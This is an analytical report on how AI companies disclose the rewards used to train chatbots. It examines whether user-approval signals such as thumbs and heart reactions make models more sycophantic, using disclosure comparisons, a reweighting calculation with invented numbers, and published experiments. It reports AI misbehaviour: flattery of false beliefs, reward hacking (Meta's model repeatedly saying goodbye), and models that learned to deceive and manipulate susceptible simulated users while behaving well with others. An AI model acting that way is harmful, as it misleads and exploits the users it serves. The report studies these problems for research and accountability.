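The goblins were easier for OpenAI to be open about than sycophancy, because they were funny and harmed nobody, whereas several of the lawsuits against the company depend on why ChatGPT agreed with its users. The audit is good evidence that OpenAI can trace a behaviour to a reward, but it doesn't show that the company would publish findings that might be used against it.

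### OpenAI's later system cards

OpenAI publishes a system card with each major model, and a reader would expect to find the training rewards described there. The training section of the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) consists mostly of two paragraphs. One lists data sources, including information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". The other explains that the models learn to reason through reinforcement learning, which helps them follow OpenAI's guidelines, but it doesn't state what the reinforcement learning rewards.

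The phrase about users is too broad to be useful here because it could mean conversation text, thumbs ratings, or both. The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) is nearly identical.

On 6 August 2026 OpenAI updated the models that people use for everyday chats in ChatGPT, including the default for free users. The accompanying card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), kept the paragraph on data but dropped the one on reinforcement learning. It has no section on sycophancy. The closest test is one of emotional reliance, in which simulated users try to get the model to break OpenAI's policies over a long conversation. This test does not check whether the model tells users that their bad ideas are good. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model for paying users, complied with the policies in 96.1% of its responses, compared with 98.9% for the model it replaced. OpenAI did not consider the difference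 statistically significant.

The GPT-6 Astra card, from September, again includes the paragraph on reinforcement learning but cuts the description of the data to one sentence, which doesn't mention users. This isn't evidence that OpenAI has stopped training on user data. It may have moved the details elsewhere, since its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which EU law requires, appeared at about the same time.

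OpenAI discloses a little more in the alignment section of the Astra card. It reports improvements to "our grading during reinforcement learning" and says that training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions. It also says it used a large set of worked examples to teach the model OpenAI's published rules for behaviour. These details hint at what OpenAI rewards and penalises, but it doesn't list the reward's components or say how it combines them.

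None of these training sections mentions user feedback as a reward. In the GPT-5.5, August and Astra cards, OpenAI describes using feedback for evaluation. It takes conversations in which users flagged a factual error and tests whether the new model does better. In this test, GPT-5.5's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often because it made more claims per response. OpenAI doesn't say whether it also uses the flags in training.

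In each of its 2026 cards, OpenAI explains how it adjusts results on HealthBench, its test of health advice, so that models can't raise their scores just by writing more. On the version for clinicians, a response loses 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, so a reader can recalculate the result with a different penalty. OpenAI gives no comparable figure for the rewards that shape the model itself.

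### Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI

Of these companies, Anthropic is the most explicit about the thumbs buttons in its product. Its *Training Data Summary* (2026) for the Claude Opus 5 model states that chats and coding sessions may be used in training if the user allows it or "explicitly reports feedback or bugs", for example by clicking a thumbs button. The summary doesn't say whether the click itself also contributes to a reward signal.

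In an assessment titled *Claude Opus 5*, the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, gives this summary a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, partly because Anthropic doesn't list the services from which it collects user data. Without that list, outsiders can't tell whether the feedback comes mainly from people chatting or from programmers, and the two groups may approve of very different things.

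Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 mentions two broad kinds of reward: verifiable rewards, which a program can check, and rewards that a generative model produces by judging the response. It gives no formula for combining them. Stanford University (2025) reports that Google significantly delayed the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5, and that British lawmakers questioned the company about its public commitments to release them.

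Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford. That makes its research paper on heart reactions more unusual, because in it Meta named user approval as a reward and gave its weight. The paper shows that a large chatbot developer can publish this information, but it is a study of experimental versions, not part of the documentation for a model release.

When xAI announced Grok 4.1 in November 2025, it said it had trained the model's style, personality and helpfulness using other reasoning models as judges. This description omits the judges' scoring instructions, and a judge told to reward a charming personality might well encourage flattery.

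### Recipes with published rewards

Developers that publicly release model weights sometimes also publish how they trained the models, as DeepSeek did in its 2025 paper on R1, a model trained to reason. For mathematics and code, the reward adds a score for a correct answer to a score for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. DeepSeek later added a reward for keeping the reasoning in one language, calculated as the proportion of words in the target language. It disclosed that this reward made the model slightly worse at the tasks, but that it kept the reward because people preferred the result.

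For general conversation, DeepSeek used reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. It used these preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, after finding that longer training with them led to *reward hacking*, in which the model raises its score without doing what the developer wanted. Judging the effect of a feedback reward therefore requires knowing how long it was used as well as how heavily it was weighted.

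Moonshot AI's 2025 report on Kimi K2 is more relevant to sycophancy. Moonshot combined checkable rewards with a judge, a version of K2 that compared responses against written criteria. In the criteria, which it published, Moonshot forbade the model to open with a compliment to the user or the question and asked the judge to look out for unwarranted flattery. It acknowledged that the criteria may also favour responses that sound confident even where the matter is uncertain. Moonshot gave no numerical weights, but readers can see what the judge was supposed to penalise and consider what it would miss.

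The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation, disclosed the most, with Tülu 3 (2024). It used much the same training method for its OLMo 2 models. In the reinforcement learning stage, a response earns 10 points if a program confirms that it is correct and 0 otherwise. The institute released the training data, the code and a reward model, so other researchers can repeat the training with a different reward and see what changes. NVIDIA also released a reward model with Nemotron-4 340B (2024). It scores responses separately for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity.

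These recipes show that publishing a reward is practical, but they reveal little about user feedback, because none of them lists ratings from a product's users among its rewards. A reward model trained on private conversations is also harder to publish than a rule that gives 10 points for a correct sum, because the model might reveal something about the people who had those conversations. A company could still disclose the weight and average scores of such a reward without releasing the model.

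The table compares these documents. "No" means the developer did not provide the information in that document or, for the 2026 OpenAI cards, in the section on training.

| Developer and document | User feedback named as a reward? | Components listed? | Weights given? | Reward model released? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, posts on GPT-4o | Yes | The thumbs reward and an unexplained primary reward | No | No |
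| OpenAI, GPT-5 card | Only for the router | A few, including the sycophancy score | No | No |
| OpenAI, goblin audit | No | The Nerdy reward | No | No |
| OpenAI, cards for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra | No | No | No | No |
| Anthropic, training data summary | As training data, but not as a reward | No | No | No |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 report | No | Two broad kinds | No | No |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 announcement | No | One broad kind | No | No |
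| Meta, paper on heart reactions | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek, R1 paper | No | Yes | Yes, as simple sums | No |
| Moonshot AI, Kimi K2 report | No | Yes, with the judge's criteria | No | In part: the judge was a version of the released model |
| Allen Institute for AI, Tülu 3 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### How the transparency index scores post-training

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is an attempt by researchers at Stanford and other universities to measure how much AI companies disclose. The newest edition found for this report is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025).

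It scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, about each company's flagship model as of May 2025. OpenAI's was o3.

In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and xAI 14. Part of the fall may come from changes to the test, because Wan and colleagues replaced 55 indicators and made others stricter. The paper also reports that companies cooperated less, with 30% of those contacted agreeing to submit a report, compared with 74% the year before.

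On the post-training indicators, seven of the 13 companies listed the capabilities they had specifically optimised for, and eight listed the risk mitigations they had added. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI reported how well their mitigations worked, and no company published enough for outsiders to reproduce those results. The table shows what some of the companies disclosed.

| Company | Lists capabilities optimised in post-training | Lists post-training mitigations | Reports how well mitigations worked |
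|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek | Yes | Yes | No |
| Google | No | Yes | No |
| IBM | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | No | No |
| OpenAI | No | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | No | No | No |

For the index, OpenAI explained how it acquires data with the o3 version of its standard sentence about data from "our users or human trainers and researchers". Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* records that the evaluators gave this answer no point because the exact methods were unclear. OpenAI also scored zero on whether it names the products whose usage data it trains on. Anthropic earned the point for acquisition methods. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes a passage from the Claude 4 system card that separately lists web pages, third parties, paid contractors, users who had opted in, and data generated inside the company.

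No indicator covers reward components or their weights. The closest one measures whether the developer clearly describes the learning objective of each training stage, and only about half the companies disclosed their stages and objectives. Anthropic received at most three points for how its model was built, and its answers on data acquisition account for all three, so it can't have earned this one. Another indicator covers whether users can submit feedback and whether the company summarises it. A company could satisfy both without revealing whether a thumbs-up affects the reward.

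## Calculating what a feedback reward does to a model

Companies rarely publish their reward weights, but anyone can calculate a weight's effect under simplified assumptions. Shapira and colleagues worked out how the reward determines the behaviour of an ideally trained model. No developer's training is ideal, but the result shows which numbers matter and how a reward for user approval can make a model more sycophantic even when another reward discourages sycophancy.

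### Training as reweighting

Maximising reward with a penalty for drifting has an exact solution. For each prompt, the probability that the ideally trained model gives a particular response is

new probability = old probability × e^(β × reward) / Z

The old probability comes from the *base model*, which is the model before reinforcement learning. Z is whatever number makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the base model gives response A half the time and response B half the time, A's reward is one point higher, and the optimization pressure β is 1. After training, A is e ≈ 2.7 times as likely as B, so the model gives A 73% of the time. If β is 2, A is 7.4 times as likely as B, and the model gives A 88% of the time.

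To apply this to sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues take prompts in which the user has signalled a false belief, and mark each response 1 if it agrees with the belief and 0 if it doesn't. They prove that training changes the share of agreeing responses by

Cov(agreement, e^(β × reward)) / Z

The covariance is calculated over the base model's responses. It is positive exactly when the multiplier in the first formula, e^(β × reward), is larger on average for agreeing responses than for correcting ones. Agreement with a false belief rises only in that case.

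When β is small, the multiplier is close to 1 + β × reward, so comparing average rewards is enough. The *reward gap* is the average reward of responses that agree with the user's false belief minus the average reward of responses that correct it. Training raises agreement if the gap is positive and lowers it if the gap is negative. The calculation doesn't use the reward model's accuracy on other prompts, so a reward model that scores code very accurately can still make a chatbot more sycophantic.

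The size of the change also depends on how much the base model's responses to the same prompt vary. Suppose the model agrees with false beliefs 30% of the time overall. If it has a 30% chance of agreeing on each prompt, training can change that rate substantially. If it always agrees on 30% of the prompts and never on the rest, no reward can change the rate, because the model never produces an alternative response for training to favour.

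If a reward model learns from paired comparisons using the Bradley–Terry formula, the average reward gap between agreeing and correcting responses equals the average log-odds that a rater prefers the agreeing one. If raters prefer the agreeing response 60% of the time in every such pair, the gap is ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41.

A majority in favour of agreement doesn't guarantee a positive gap, because log-odds give strong preferences extra weight. Suppose 90% of agreeing responses each beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% each win only 1% of the time. Agreeing responses win 54% of comparisons overall, but the gap is about −0.09.

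Shapira and colleagues conjecture that rewards favor sycophancy more when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, as happens with thumbs ratings.

### Adding a thumbs reward to a primary reward

Shapira and colleagues treat the reward as a single number. Splitting it into components goes beyond their paper, but takes only one step. If the total reward is a weighted sum, its average is the same weighted sum of the components' averages, so

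total gap = w₁ × gap₁ + w₂ × gap₂ + …

Developers do add rewards in this way. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI added a weighted sum of scores for following safety rules to a reward model's helpfulness score.

The following example uses invented numbers, not estimates for GPT-4o. The base model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and β is 1. Each reward gives all agreeing responses one score and all correcting responses another. The primary reward has a weight of 1 and a gap of −1.0, which favours correction. The thumbs reward has a weight of w and a gap of +1.5.

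The calculation is easiest with odds, the chance of agreement divided by the chance of correction. Training multiplies the odds by e^(β × total gap). With w = 0.5, the steps are:

1. Odds before training: 0.3 / 0.7 = 0.429
2. Total gap: 1 × (−1.0) + 0.5 × 1.5 = −0.25
3. Odds after training: 0.429 × e^(−0.25) = 0.429 × 0.779 = 0.334
4. Chance of agreement: 0.334 / (1 + 0.334) = 25.0%

The table repeats this for other weights, and for twice the optimization pressure.

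| Weight of thumbs reward (w) | Total gap | Agreement after training, β = 1 | Agreement after training, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.0 | 13.6% | 5.5% |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 25.0% | 20.6% |
| 0.667 | 0 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 1 | +0.5 | 41.4% | 53.8% |

At w = 0.5, the total reward still favours correction, and the trained model agrees with false beliefs less often than the base model. But it agrees nearly twice as often as it would have without the thumbs reward. A company could truthfully report that its training reduced sycophancy even though the thumbs reward increased it. The company would need an ablation to measure that effect.

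The two rewards cancel at a weight of 1.0 / 1.5 = 0.667. Training harder makes the model less sycophantic than the base model below that weight and more sycophantic above it.

### How a neutral signal can weaken the primary reward

OpenAI believed that the April 2025 changes had together weakened its primary reward. In the example so far, the thumbs reward weakens it by pulling in the opposite direction, but a signal with no gap can have a similar effect if the weights must add up to 1.

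Suppose the primary reward starts with all the weight, and the developer moves half of it to a new signal that scores agreeing and correcting responses equally. The total gap shrinks from −1.0 to 0.5 × (−1.0) + 0.5 × 0 = −0.5, and agreement after training rises from 13.6% to 20.6%. Agreement rises because the primary reward, which discourages flattery, now has half its original weight.

If the developer instead leaves the primary reward's weight at 1 and adds the neutral signal, the gap stays at −1.0 and agreement stays at 13.6%. Dilution therefore depends on whether training rescales the total.

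Some popular algorithms rescale the total reward. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several responses to a prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average total reward from each response's total, then divides by the standard deviation of the totals. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that when the reward's components are unrelated, each one's correlation with the resulting training signal is its standard deviation divided by that of the total. Adding an unrelated signal with the same standard deviation as the primary reward raises the total's standard deviation by about 41%, which cuts the primary reward's contribution by 29%. OpenAI's posts don't reveal whether its training rescaled rewards this way.

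Several small changes can also add up. Suppose a developer tests three changes, each adding 0.2 to the total gap. Each alone raises agreement from 13.6% to 16.1%, a difference that a small test could easily miss. Together they raise it to 22.3%, an increase slightly larger than the sum of the separate effects.

Some changes can have this effect without altering the rewards. If fresher data made the base model agree 40% of the time instead of 30%, the primary reward alone would reduce agreement to 19.7% rather than 13.6%. OpenAI's other changes could have contributed in this way, though there is no public evidence that they did.

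### Why a weight means nothing without a scale

If a developer doubles every score that a component gives and halves its weight, the total reward of every response stays the same. In the worked example, a thumbs reward with a gap of 1.5 and a weight of 0.5 has the same effect as one with a gap of 3.0 and a weight of 0.25, because the effect depends only on the product of weight and gap.

Reward definitions that look equivalent can differ considerably in scale. Suppose a classifier predicts that users would give a thumbs-up to 60% of responses that agree with them and 30% of responses that correct them. The gap is 0.3 if the reward is the predicted probability, but about 1.25 if it is the log-odds of a thumbs-up, which such classifiers usually compute first. A disclosed weight of 1 would therefore mean roughly four times as much pressure toward agreement if the reward is the log-odds.

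Ichihara and colleagues showed how much harm mismatched reward scales can do. They trained small models to translate English into readable Japanese, using the sum of an accuracy reward and a readability reward. The readability scores varied more, so GRPO mostly optimized readability. With a Llama model, readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one case the model avoided difficult Japanese words by answering in English. A separate model acting as judge chose the trained model's translations over the original model's only 35.6% of the time. When the researchers rescaled each reward separately before adding them, the figure rose to 68.8%.

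### Where the calculation can go wrong

#### Rewards that don't simply add up

Some developers combine rewards in ways that a weighted sum doesn't capture. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes giving one reward only if another passes a threshold. If a developer gave the thumbs reward only to accurate responses, a response that agreed with a false belief could never earn it. The method in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) puts each score through a curve that flattens at the top, so a very high score on one component can't make up for a poor score on another. In both cases the gap in the total reward still matters, but outsiders can't calculate it from the weights and the gaps in the separate rewards.

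The formula also assumes that every component scores the same responses. When Han and colleagues trained on heart reactions, different rewards applied to different prompts, so the effect of one reward on another's prompts depended on how far habits learned on one set of prompts carried over to the other.

#### Rare responses with very high rewards

The worked example gives every agreeing response the same reward. Real rewards vary, and at high pressure a few extreme scores can matter more than the average. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which rare, highly rewarded corrections reverse the effect of a positive gap. Rare, highly rewarded agreeing responses can likewise reverse the effect of a negative gap, which is more worrying for a feedback reward.

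Suppose every correcting response scores 1. Of the agreeing responses, 99 in 100 score 0 and one, an irresistibly charming one, scores 5. The average for agreement is 0.05, so the gap is −0.95 and the reward seems to discourage sycophancy. Starting from 30%, agreement after training is:

- 22.4% at β = 0.5
- 28.1% at β = 1
- 92.8% at β = 2

At the highest pressure, the multiplier for the charming response is e^10, or about 22,000, compared with 7.4 for a correction. The model learns to give the charming response almost every time. Readers could not have predicted this from a published average gap, so they would also need to know how the highest scores were distributed.

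#### Unknown pressure and incomplete training

Outsiders often can't find a value for β. Lambert notes that most training with human feedback still includes a KL penalty, whose coefficient corresponds to 1/β. But *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points to recent large-scale training that succeeded without the penalty. Such training has no β to disclose, and the pressure depends on factors such as the length of training.

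Training may also stop far from the ideal solution. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) shows that when the responses to a prompt all get similar rewards, the updates to the model become very small. A primary reward that is only slightly higher for corrections might therefore have little effect in the time available.

Liu and colleagues found that real training can respond to a reward's weight quite differently than the formula predicts. They trained a model on mathematics with one reward for correct answers and another for keeping responses under 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). On a set of competition problems, standard GRPO reduced the share of overlong responses from 85.6% to 2.1%. Halving the length reward's weight changed that share by less than one percentage point. If the length reward alone had caused the original drop and training had been ideal, halving the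 weight would have raised the share to about 26%. Overlong responses became clearly more common only when the researchers cut the weight to a quarter of its original value.

Their explanation is that the model learns to earn the easier reward first, almost regardless of the weights. Pleasing a user may well be easier than being right, so a company that halves the weight of a thumbs reward can't assume the effect is halved too, and has to train the model to measure it.

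### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues tested their theory in two stages. They first took questions from public test sets, including TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, and added pressure from the user. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In others, the user challenges a correct answer and asks whether the model is sure.

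For each prompt, a model wrote 64 responses under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate. Three public reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, then scored the responses. The supportive responses scored higher than the accurate ones for roughly 30–40% of prompts, and slightly more often when the user challenged an earlier answer. The larger reward models did no better than the smallest.

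These reward models therefore scored correction higher on most prompts but agreement higher on a large minority. The instructions to support the user may also have made those responses more encouraging in tone. The researchers didn't control for length or for the strength of positive language, so part of the gap could come from the models rewarding enthusiasm rather than agreement.

In the second stage, they tested whether the sign of the gap predicted the effect of optimization. They used *best-of-N* selection, in which a model writes N responses and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. This involves no training, but a larger N has a similar effect to a larger β. As N grew, the selected responses agreed with the user more often on prompts with a positive gap and less often on prompts with a negative gap.

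This is good evidence that the sign of the gap is informative, especially as the responses used to measure it came from a different model. It is weaker evidence about the effect of training. The researchers found that the model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before, but they report this for all prompts together, so the result doesn't show that agreement rose where the gap was positive and fell where it was negative.

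Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta have since trained versions of a small Llama model on different rewards (*From Preference Data to Personalization*, 2026). Another language model scored the responses during GRPO training. The researchers picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make the scoring model favour sycophancy. For each value, they trained one model with scoring instructions that emphasised it and another with instructions that emphasised its opposite.

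After 1,000 steps, the models trained to show these values agreed inappropriately with users 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for their counterparts. The rate was higher for all 20 values. The gap grew with training, from 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps to 1.1 after 250 and 1.7 after 500, as expected if longer training acts like higher pressure.

In the worked example's terms, the emphasised instructions multiplied the odds of agreement by about 1.13, whereas raising w from 0 to 1 multiplies them by about 4.5. The invented thumbs reward is far stronger than anything in this experiment. The experiment may overstate the typical effect, because the researchers chose values likely to have an effect. When they repeated it with 20 randomly chosen values, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it.

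### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues also propose a way to stop training from increasing sycophancy. On prompts where the user has signalled a false belief, the developer subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of every response that agrees:

corrected reward = reward − λ × agreement

The right λ is just large enough to bring agreement back to the base model's rate. If the reward is constant within each kind of response, λ equals the total gap, or zero if the gap is negative. If rewards vary within a kind, λ is (1/β) × ln(average multiplier for agreeing responses / average multiplier for correcting responses), or zero if that is negative. The researchers prove that using this λ makes the smallest change to the trained model, measured by KL divergence, that prevents an increase in agreement. The change shifts probability from agreeing to correcting responses without altering the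 relative probabilities within either group.

In the worked example with w = 1, the penalty would be 0.5 and agreement would fall from 41.4% to the base model's 30%, which is more than twice the 13.6% the developer had before adding the thumbs reward. With w = 0.5, the thumbs reward raises agreement from 13.6% to 25.0%, but the penalty would be zero because agreement is still below the base rate. The method therefore protects against a model becoming more sycophantic than the base model, but it can still become more sycophantic than the last release. Cancelling the thumbs reward's whole effect on agreement would require a penalty of 1.5 × w.

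Calculating a separate penalty for each prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single value for all prompts that contain false beliefs. The developer also needs an automatic detector for responses that agree with such a belief. Agreement is often implied rather than stated, and a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn forms of agreement that the detector misses.

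The researchers didn't test their penalty, but Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, had already tried something similar. They trained a small classifier to recognise sycophancy from a reward model's internal activity, and subtracted its score from the reward. To deal with the problem of scale, they weighted the penalty so that it varied three-quarters as much as the original reward.

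Papadatos and Freedman then asked a chatbot for feedback on 300 poems, telling it either that the user liked the poem or that the user disliked it, and selected the highest-scoring of up to 32 responses. Choosing from more responses made the feedback depend more on the user's opinion under the original reward, and less once the penalty was added. Because they changed only which response was selected, the chatbot could not learn to evade the classifier, as it might during reinforcement learning.

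## Testing whether user approval rewards flattery

A developer needs to know the reward gap to calculate how a thumbs reward affects a model. No chatbot company is known to have published that gap for its own users' ratings. Researchers have studied the question indirectly, by training a chatbot on user approval and by testing which answers people prefer. Approval generally seems to favour agreement. The average preference for agreement is modest, but it may be much stronger when users want to hear that they were in the right.

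### Meta's live experiment

Meta's experiment with heart reactions is the closest thing to a public test of a reward based on thumbs ratings. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, changing only the weight on the reward for predicted hearts. The other two rewards, for helpfulness and safety, came from expert annotators' comparisons. Meta then randomly assigned users of its chatbot to one of the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

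| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts received, compared with baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrongful refusals on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Training on approval clearly produced more approval. Hearts are rare, so the increase was from about 1,000 to about 1,280 per million messages. The 95% confidence interval for the increase is about 19% to 37% for the aggressive version and just under 1% to 19% for the moderate version. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the researchers treated every prompt as independent when they had randomised users, and one user may send many prompts. Under a stricter calculation, the aggressive version's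 gain would almost certainly remain statistically significant, but the moderate version's might not.

The versions that earned more hearts scored lower on helpfulness. Meta reports a drop of 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one, but percentages of a reward score mean little because its zero point is arbitrary. The difference between scores is easier to interpret. If the published scores are on the reward model's original scale, the aggressive version's 0.25-point drop implies, under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 56% chance that an annotator would prefer the baseline's response.

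Han and colleagues attribute the loss to rewards competing for a fixed optimization budget. They left the helpfulness weight at 0.7, but adding the heart reward cut helpfulness's share of the total weight from 70% to 54% in the aggressive version. They also found that hearts and helpfulness were generally positively correlated, which makes it less likely that the two rewards conflicted. This is good evidence that an approval reward can weaken another reward by diluting it, as OpenAI suspected had happened with GPT-4o.

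#### What the model learned

The most visible change was in tone. The researchers read samples and ran a sentiment classifier, and found that the model had become more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Its responses were about as long as before, so users weren't simply rewarding length. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

Both versions trained on heart reactions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The aggressive version also sometimes ended conversations for no reason, which Han and colleagues call reward hacking. When one user repeatedly typed gibberish, for example, it kept saying goodbye.

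The farewells probably explain little of the 28% increase in hearts. If "bye" doubled the chance of a heart, as it had in the training data, raising its share from 0.72% to 2.8% would have increased hearts by only about 2%. The rest presumably came from the warmer tone. A developer could therefore remove the obvious hack and still have a model that training on approval had changed considerably.

Meta didn't test whether the warmer versions agreed more with false beliefs, but there is some reason to expect that they did. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in *Nature* by Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues, who showed that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. The heart reward model was poor at judging factual accuracy, so it would have done little to discourage warm but false answers.

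Han and colleagues thought the moderate version struck a healthy balance, and they found that trying several weights was effective in limiting the hacking. They suggest that future work reward hearts only when a response also scores well for helpfulness. That should stop pointless goodbyes, but it would stop flattery only if the helpfulness reward reliably scored flattery low.

### Simulated users who are easy to manipulate

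In an earlier experiment, from 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues tested whether user feedback could teach language models to manipulate people, a worse problem than flattery. They trained models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom responded well to manipulation. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive these users. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. Further safety training and AI judges that filtered out bad responses helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

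The researchers designed the susceptible users, so the experiment shows that a feedback reward can produce this behaviour, but not how often it does in a real product. Meta's later experiment used real people and found nothing as harmful. But Meta mostly compared averages and read samples of responses, so it could easily have missed a model that manipulated one user in 50.

### What people approve of

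The view that human approval causes sycophancy comes largely from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, a 2023 paper by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic. They found sycophancy in five AI assistants, and that both people and the reward models trained on people's choices sometimes ranked a well-written sycophantic response above a correct one.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested this preference in two preregistered experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. People rated sycophantic responses as higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again, even though it made them less inclined to repair the relationship. Because this was an experiment, the higher ratings can be attributed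 to the sycophancy itself. The result concerns personal conflicts, though, where there is often no fact to check. The researchers also collected ratings from their participants, whereas a product gets feedback clicks from the few users who choose to give it.

Anthropic has since studied real thumbs ratings. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude to find conversations that could distort users' beliefs, or in which users handed over their moral judgements or personal decisions to the chatbot. In feedback data from Claude.ai, conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of these had a higher thumbs-up rate than the baseline.

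This is the most direct evidence available, because the ratings came from a real product, but it has two weaknesses as a measure of flattery. First, a user can hand over a decision without being flattered, and someone who asks for a ready-made message may simply be pleased to get one. Second, topic may explain part of the difference in ratings. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk, compared with under 1% of those about software development. If users rate conversations about relationships more favorably than those about software, risky conversations would get better ratings even if flattery had no effect. Comparing ratings within each topic would help separate the effect of flattery from that of topic.

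The risk of distorted beliefs is closer to sycophancy. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025, Sharma and colleagues found a severe risk of this kind in 0.076%. The chatbot usually created the risk by validating what the user already believed, and seldom by making something up. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability in the user, so real users include a susceptible minority like the one in the 2024 simulations.

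They also found that users who had sent messages drafted by the chatbot often regretted it, sometimes immediately, while those who had acted on distorted beliefs mostly went on believing them. This matters for OpenAI's promise to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Asking users weeks later whether the advice was good might identify the messages they regret, but users who still hold a distorted belief will probably give another thumbs-up.

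A separate reward for honesty doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Sharma and colleagues used synthetic prompts to test a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. The model sometimes scored the riskier response higher, and didn't reliably discourage such responses. OpenAI's primary reward could have had the same weakness.

#### Users who notice the flattery

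Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, reviewed how researchers measured sycophancy and found no work in their sample that examined how people perceived it. Perception matters because a user who recognises flattery may well rate it differently from one who takes it as a fair assessment.

Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, looked for such perceptions in 3,600 posts and 140,416 comments from Reddit's ChatGPT forum from the second half of 2025. Some users detected flattery by proposing deliberately bad ideas, and others by putting the same question to a rival chatbot. Many found the praise irritating, but others valued it, especially people who were isolated or dealing with trauma, and some compared it to good therapy.

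The researchers estimated that 9.96% of the discussion was positive about sycophancy or related behaviour and 9.46% was negative. These figures are rough because they come from counting words on a list of emotional terms, and even a complaint that ChatGPT calls every question "beautiful" contains a positive word. The figures also describe people who post about ChatGPT, and the dataset contains no thumbs ratings.

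The posts are more useful for showing why dissatisfaction might never appear in the ratings. One user had learned to skip the compliments, which gives a developer no signal. About 8% of the discussion concerned custom instructions for reducing the flattery. Some users switched to another chatbot, which removes their preferences from the data and leaves those of people who like the flattery.

### How strong is the preference?

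Bhattacharjee and colleagues provide the best numbers for estimating a reward gap. They used an AI grader to rate responses from three public datasets in which people had chosen between chatbot responses. The seven-step scale ran from strong challenge to explicit validation. The grader also judged whether the user's claim was valid. It matched people's judgements about 92% of the time.

In Chatbot Arena, visitors to a public website write a prompt and vote between two models' answers. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, paid workers chose the more helpful response as if they had written the request themselves. Community Alignment, built to study differences in values, contains choices by people in five countries.

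In all three, people preferred the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one, but ties were common. Excluding ties, the log-odds that people preferred the more agreeable response give a rough estimate of the reward gap. In Chatbot Arena, for example, this is ln(28.4/19.8) ≈ 0.36. The last column repeats the calculation for cases where the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. The paper gives only the difference between wins and losses for those cases, so the column's values are calculated as if ties were as common as in the whole dataset.

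| Dataset | Preferred response was more agreeable | Preferred response was less agreeable | Implied gap, all claims | Implied gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | 0.36 | 1.06 |
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | 0.10 | −0.15 |

These gaps are estimates based on someone else's percentages, not measurements. Responses only one step apart on the scale can count as different, so the gap between outright agreement and outright correction could be larger. The 1.06 figure would fall to about 0.5 if that group had no ties. The group may also be small, since the paper reports any group with more than 100 comparisons.

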